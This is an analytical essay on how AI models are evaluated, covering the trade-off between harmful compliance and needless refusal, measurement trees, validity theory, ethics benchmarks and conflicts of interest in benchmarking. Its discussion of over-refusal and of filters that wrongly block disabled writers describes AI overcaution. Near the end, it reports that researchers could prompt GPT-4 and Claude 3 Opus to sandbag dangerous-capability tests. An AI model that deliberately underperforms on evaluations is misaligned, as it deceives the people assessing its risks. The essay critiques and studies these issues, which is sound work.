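Suppose model A complies with 2 percent of harmful requests and refuses 20 percent of harmless ones. Model B complies with 6 percent of the harmful requests but refuses only 5 percent of the harmless ones. To rank them with a single number, a team has to decide how much worse harmful compliance is than needless refusal. If harmful compliance counts $w$ times as much, each model's penalty is

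$$\text{penalty}=w\times\text{harmful compliance}+\text{needless refusal}.$$

| Weight on harmful compliance | Model A's penalty | Model B's penalty | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 11 | B |
| 3.75 | 27.5 | 27.5 | Tie |
| 5 | 30 | 35 | A |

The order flips at $w=3.75$, where $2w+20=6w+5$. A team that adds the two percentages and calls the result a safety score has chosen B, perhaps without realizing it.

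The weight applies to the two rates, and it can mean something quite different for individual requests. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's requests are harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, model A would then answer 2 harmful ones and refuse 1,980 harmless ones, while model B would answer 6 and refuse 495. Choosing A prevents four harmful answers at the cost of 1,485 extra refusals, or about 371 refusals for each harmful answer. If a share $p$ of requests is harmful, the break-even number of refusals is

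$$3.75\times\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

It falls to 3.75 only when half of all requests are harmful. A weight that seems reasonable for a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests could therefore be hard to defend for a product whose users are nearly all harmless.

Whether four harmful answers outweigh 1,485 refusals also depends on the content of the answers and of the refused requests. A rude limerick is less serious than instructions for poisoning someone, and refusing a recipe is less serious than refusing to tell a woman how to leave a violent husband. A single weight ignores these differences. Some people would reject the trade and set a cap instead, for example by excluding any model that complies with more than 3 percent of harmful requests. That would leave only A. But a cap of 7 percent would admit both models, and B would win on refusals, so choosing the cap is also a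 value judgement.

A team can make its decision easier to dispute by publishing both rates and the weight at which the ranking reverses. A reader can then see that B is better if harmful compliance is twice as bad, but A is better if it is ten times as bad.

### Measurement trees

This is simple with two rates, but many evaluations combine dozens of numbers. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes *measurement trees* to keep track of how the numbers combine. The leaves of a tree are the raw data, such as one person's answer to one question. Each node above them represents a construct and has a stated rule for summarizing the nodes below it, such as taking their average or maximum. The top node gives the overall score, which a reader can trace back to the data that produced it.

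Greenberg and colleagues tried this on three chatbots, which planned trips, summarized television shows without spoilers, and planned meals. Nineteen people used the chatbots in field tests, 51 tried to make them misbehave, and experts annotated 196 conversations. The researchers converted all results to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers meant a greater risk that the chatbot would be unreliable or unfit for its purpose.

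The meal planner scored 6.30 in scripted tests, 3.39 when people tried to make it misbehave, and 2.80 in field tests. The top level of the tree took the maximum of these scores, so the overall risk was 6.30. An average would have been about 4.16, because the better results would have partly offset the worst one. Taking the maximum treats one bad result as reason enough for concern. It is also more easily distorted by chance, because the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores behind the 6.30 came from small samples.

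Anyone who disagrees with using the maximum can see that rule in the tree and recalculate the score, but the tree gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. It also doesn't show which constructs are missing. If nobody added a node for demeaning replies, a chatbot could insult its users and still get a low risk score.

The mathematics of the trees has the same limit. Greenberg and colleagues define an order between two trees of the same shape with the same rules. If $F_k$ is the value at node $k$, then

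$$M_1\preceq M_2\quad\text{only if}\quad F_k(M_1)\le F_k(M_2)\ \text{for every node }k.$$

This is a *partial* order, which leaves some pairs unranked. It doesn't rank models A and B, because A is better on harmful compliance and B is better on refusals. To rank them, people have to choose how much weight to give each measure.

Greenberg and colleagues suggest that trees may also reduce gaming, where developers raise a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. That probably depends on the rule, because a developer can lower an average by fixing whichever problem is easiest but can lower a maximum only by fixing the worst one. The trees do not yet show uncertainty, so Greenberg and colleagues use them to describe chatbots and advise against using them to rank chatbots.

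### Does the use of a score affect its validity?

A team that publishes its metric's weights still can't control how others use the score. Psychometricians have argued for more than 30 years over whether the effects of using a test bear on its validity.

Messick held that value judgements are part of validity, which for him concerned both the meaning of a score and the actions people take because of it. He also worried that a construct's name can make it seem simpler than it is. The name "safety score", for example, suggests that safety is one thing, although several analyses of safety benchmarks have found two or three dimensions. The testing researcher Gregory Cizek objects that Messick's definition mixes up what a score means with whether people should use it, and that these questions need different evidence.

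*A Misunderstood Grail* (Popham, 2008) defines validity more narrowly, as the accuracy of an inference about a test taker from a score. Popham agreed that the effects of tests matter but thought that calling them a kind of validity confused people. A slide from NAGB, which sets policy for a national school test in the United States, gives Cizek's example of an accurate cancer test, which remains accurate even if some patients who test positive kill themselves. The deaths are a reason to change how doctors deliver the news, but they are not evidence about who has cancer.

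The same conclusion follows from the causal theory in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), because nothing that happens after scoring can change what caused the scores. In other work, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh separate the question of what validity means from the ethical question of when and how to use scores. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, defend keeping politics and science apart. Borsboom (2017) adds that social consequences are not out there to be discovered like subatomic particles, and doubts that testing agencies will generally "end up on the good side of history." If people disagree about whether an effect is bad, an agency that counts the effect when judging validity is presenting a political opinion as a scientific finding.

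Shepard (2016) defends the broader view of validity. She argues that a simple definition is not a goal in itself, since validating a test is a form of theory testing, which is complicated. She also points out that testing specialists have already taught policy-makers and citizens to use the word "valid". A school board told that a test is valid will probably assume it is safe to use.

Including consequences in the definition has not led many people to study them. NCME's *where my social justice warriors at* (2019), a piece from an association of educational testing specialists, reports a literature search that found only 16 studies of social consequences since 1999, when the profession's official standards listed consequences as a source of validity evidence. Critics can take this to mean that the broad definition doesn't work. Its defenders can reply that even fewer researchers would study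 consequences if the standards stopped listing them.

The two views differ less than they seem to, because many bad uses of a score rest on a bad inference. Popham gives the example of judging teachers by their pupils' test scores. The scores may show what the pupils know, but concluding that the teacher caused it requires a second inference, which fails if the scores depend mostly on family income. So Popham would reject this use for its inaccuracy alone.

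Wallach and colleagues warn that if a company uses measurements of demeaning text to suppress it, the filter may block replies to members of the groups it is meant to protect, such as people who want help writing about their own lives. Suppose a chatbot sends 10,000 replies, 200 of them to disabled people writing about how others have treated them. The filter wrongly blocks 40 of these 200 replies and 49 of the other 9,800. The overall rate of wrongful blocks is below 1 percent, which looks excellent, but disabled writers receive 2 percent of the replies and 45 percent of the wrongful blocks. If the company tunes the filter only to minimize the demeaning text that gets through, making it stricter improves the score while wrongly blocking more replies to these writers.

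Some of those blocks happen because the filter misclassifies a quoted insult as an insult. Both camps would call that a failure of validity. In other cases the filter may be right by the team's definition, as it might be when a disabled comedian asks for a joke that really does compare disabled people to furniture. For Borsboom, the measurement is then valid and the company is wrong to block the joke. For Messick, the score is not valid as a filter because the evidence does not support that use, though it may be valid for comparing chatbots.

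The definition of validity matters most because it determines who has to check the metric's effects. Under Messick's definition, the team can't call its metric valid for filtering until it has found out whose replies the filter blocks. Under Borsboom's, the team can publish the metric and leave that question to an ethical review, which works only if the company holds one. Borsboom's narrower definition is clearer, and a team loses nothing by adopting it if it separately reports how accurately the metric finds demeaning text and what happened to each group when the company used it.

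### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that it is impossible to score a model's own ethics, which some researchers want to do. A benchmark compares a model's answers with the right ones, so an ethics benchmark would need moral truths that people can know.

Several researchers have proposed moral dilemmas as test items. In the most famous one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their total consequences, would typically act in both cases. Followers of Kant would not push the person, because doing so treats a human being merely as a means. Philosophers design such cases to bring out this conflict, so the cases have no right answer.

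The Moral Machine, an online game from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A team could score a language model by how closely it matches the players' average choice. But the score would measure agreement with the people who happened to play, and the team would need a further argument to show that a car ought to do what those players chose.

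Philosophers disagree about whether moral facts exist. Realists think "murder is wrong" is true regardless of anyone's opinion, emotivists think it expresses a feeling, and error theorists think all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni take no side, but they object that benchmark makers assume realism without defending it. They add that even if realism is true, no test set can cover the world's endless rare situations, and a mistake in one of them could do serious harm.

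They therefore want researchers to say that model $M$ aligns with values $V$ in context $C$, instead of claiming that it "is ethical". The chatbot team might report that, in English customer-service chats, its chatbot follows a standard agreed with disabled customers, which would let everyone see whose values the team measured.

The argument works well against a general ethics score but less well against narrower tests. A realist and an emotivist can agree that a chatbot should not help a man track down a former wife who is hiding from him. A test made of such cases requires agreement about the answers, which is much easier to get than agreement about the nature of morality. The point about rare situations also applies to driving tests and medical exams. It means that a good score is no guarantee, but not that the score is meaningless. LaCroix and Luccioni's formula also leaves the choice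 of $V$ open, so a company could pick values that its model already satisfies.

Rebecca Johnson (2026) offers a pluralist reply in *Measuring the Machine*, her University of Sydney thesis. She argues that evaluation should describe the values a model expresses instead of prescribing the right ones, and report whole distributions of answers instead of single verdicts. Her World Values Benchmark uses questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and freedom. It estimates the model's probability of giving each answer, averages over several wordings, and compares the result with each country's answers.

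The comparison uses *KL divergence*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. In one common form,

$$D=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of a country's people who choose answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's probability for it. Suppose 51 percent of people in one country and 95 percent in another answer "no" to some question, and the model's probability of "no" is 60 percent. A test that looked only at the majority answer would find that the model agrees with both countries. The divergences are about 0.02 and 0.33, so the model is much closer to the country that is evenly split.

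Johnson tested PaLM, a Google model from 2022, and found that its answers to a question about whether people would object to gay neighbors were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. PaLM's age makes this weak evidence about current models. Johnson sensibly averaged over wordings, because another Google model from that year gave divergent answers when she changed "important" to "unimportant" in a question about family.

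Describing values this way avoids having to define correct moral answers, but anyone deciding whether to release the model still needs a standard. If a model answers a question about gay neighbors as the average Russian would, a company in Amsterdam has to judge whether that is a defect. Comparing models with countries is also a choice, since a national average can hide the views of the minority the question is about. A model's survey answers also may not predict what it does, as Jung and colleagues found with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and other tests.

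### Testing reasons instead of verdicts

A third approach is to ask whether a model reaches its verdicts for good reasons. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) find three faults in existing moral tests. The tests rely on prepared scenarios that point out the morally important facts, check whether the model predicts the expected verdict rather than how it reasons, and rarely test whether it notices that it needs more information. A nurse deciding whether to call a patient's daughter must work out which facts matter, and may first have to find out whether the patient would want the call. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, also worry that existing evaluations may miss the reasoning that real decisions require.

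The most prominent recent proposal is *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Haas, Bridgers and Manzini published in *Nature* in February 2026 with colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities. It distinguishes *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, the paper calls competence "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale." A model that had only learned which answers sound right could go wrong in unfamiliar cases.

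Haas and colleagues recommend combining tests that try to confirm competence with tests that try to break it, much like a linguist's test suite. Suppose a model advises a hospital on which of two patients should get a kidney. The advice should be able to change if a tester changes how urgently one patient needs it, but should stay the same if the tester changes only the patients' names or order. Comparing the answers gives better evidence than asking the model to explain itself, because the explanation might have little to do with what produced the answer.

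Testing for competence still requires moral agreement. The answer key lists relevant considerations instead of verdicts, and whoever writes it makes a moral judgement about what is relevant. People who disagree about who should get a liver may also disagree about whether a patient's past drinking matters. But people who weigh considerations differently often accept the same list, so such a key should be easier to agree on than a list of verdicts. Haas and colleagues treat moral pluralism as one of the main difficulties for systems used worldwide.

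"Moral competence" needs a definition, like any other construct. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, finds that recent benchmarks define it differently, which leads to different conclusions about what models can do. The roadmap is a research plan, and its value will depend on whether tests built on it predict how models behave outside of tests.

### Who benefits from benchmarks

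High scores attract customers, investors and citations, so the people who choose and report them have a stake in the results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes many benchmarks as products of an industry that tests what is likely to be profitable. It also cites a finding that companies' share of the biggest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

Developers have little reason to reveal that a score is too high. In a 2024 study that the review cites, only 9 of 30 models came with a report on whether their training data overlapped with the test data. Such overlap can greatly inflate scores. In 2023, GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from a programming competition site if they were published before September 5, 2021, but it could solve none published later. Regulation may instead give developers a reason to want low scores on tests for dangerous abilities.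 Researchers could prompt GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on such tests while doing as well as before on harmless ones.

The review also reports a strong consensus that benchmarks promote particular views of the world. But it gathered papers by starting with well-known critiques and following the citations, and by default it excluded papers whose main purpose was to propose a new benchmark. Critics who cite each other could be expected to agree. The review is a useful list of what can go wrong with benchmarks, but it can't show how often these problems occur.

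Branford and Kraft describe the culture of benchmarking as oppressive. They find in it four of the five "faces" of oppression distinguished by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young.

| Face of oppression | What Branford and Kraft have in mind |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | Many researchers work to raise scores, and rich companies collect most of the benefit |
| Marginalization | People without large computers, or who work on less common languages, get little recognition |
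| Powerlessness | Users and many researchers have to accept standards they had no part in setting |
| Cultural imperialism | One group's idea of a good answer passes for a neutral standard |

They believe that most of the people involved mean well and that the harm comes from many ordinary decisions combined. They still call the injustice avoidable, because a few powerful companies could change the system but have not.

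Their clearest evidence of misconduct concerns individual companies. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, and then advertised its o3 model partly by its score on them. Neither organization disclosed the funding until o3's release, and their agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems was only verbal. This is a serious conflict of interest, but it does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems or that o3's score was too high. At Meta, former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun admitted that the results for the company's Llama 4 models were "fudged a little bit," with different models used for different benchmarks.

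Some of the paper's broader claims are too strong. Branford and Kraft write that many highly visible benchmarks do nothing more than mislead the public and exclude outsiders. But ImageNet's rankings held up on new images, and a single number based on 38 benchmarks explained most of the variation in the length of tasks that models could complete. Branford and Kraft also cite Bean and colleagues' review for the claim that more than half of benchmarks have a contested definition or none. The arithmetic is right, since the share is about 59 percent, but that figure includes benchmarks whose makers explained their choice of a contested definition, and the reviewers' coding of definitions was unreliable.

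It is also harder to argue that researchers are exploited than that low-paid workers are. Branford and Kraft consider the objection that anyone can use a public benchmark, and reply that large companies are best placed to profit from the results. They are also best placed to profit from nearly all published research. A public test also lets an unknown group show that its method beats a famous laboratory's, which would be harder if people judged methods only by reputation.

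The claim about marginalization is more convincing because its mechanism is specific. Data are expensive, so a developer has little reason to buy Yoruba text if the benchmarks that customers read are all in English. The paper argues for this effect but doesn't measure it. Researchers could test it by checking whether developers collect more data in a language after a prominent benchmark adds it.

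### The people who label the data

Annotators best fit the description of exploitation and powerlessness. Branford and Kraft report that the people who write and label test items often have low and unstable pay, work alone, and suffer physical and psychological distress. Wallach and colleagues say that a team should examine consequences such as unfair pay and a lack of support for people who read distressing text. They add that training and pilot studies, which are standard ways to improve labels, can burn annotators out if the training is burdensome or there are too many pilots.

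Treating annotators poorly can also affect the score. Branford and Kraft cite research suggesting that annotators who depend on the income and work under strict supervision tend to reproduce their client's views. The team could then mistake high inter-rater agreement for agreement about what is harmful. Keeping every individual label, as perspectivists recommend, would not recover opinions that annotators did not feel free to express.

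Including more harmful replies in a sample can give a better test of how well raters agree, but it also makes their work more distressing. In the chatbot team's sample, raters flagged 80 of the 500 replies, so the three raters read flagged replies 240 times in total. If half of the 500 replies were harmful, that total would rise to 750. A model judge could rate some of the worst material once the team has checked its ratings against people's on a small sample. The team could also let raters skip any reply without losing pay, but it would need to record the skips because the skipped replies may be the most harmful.
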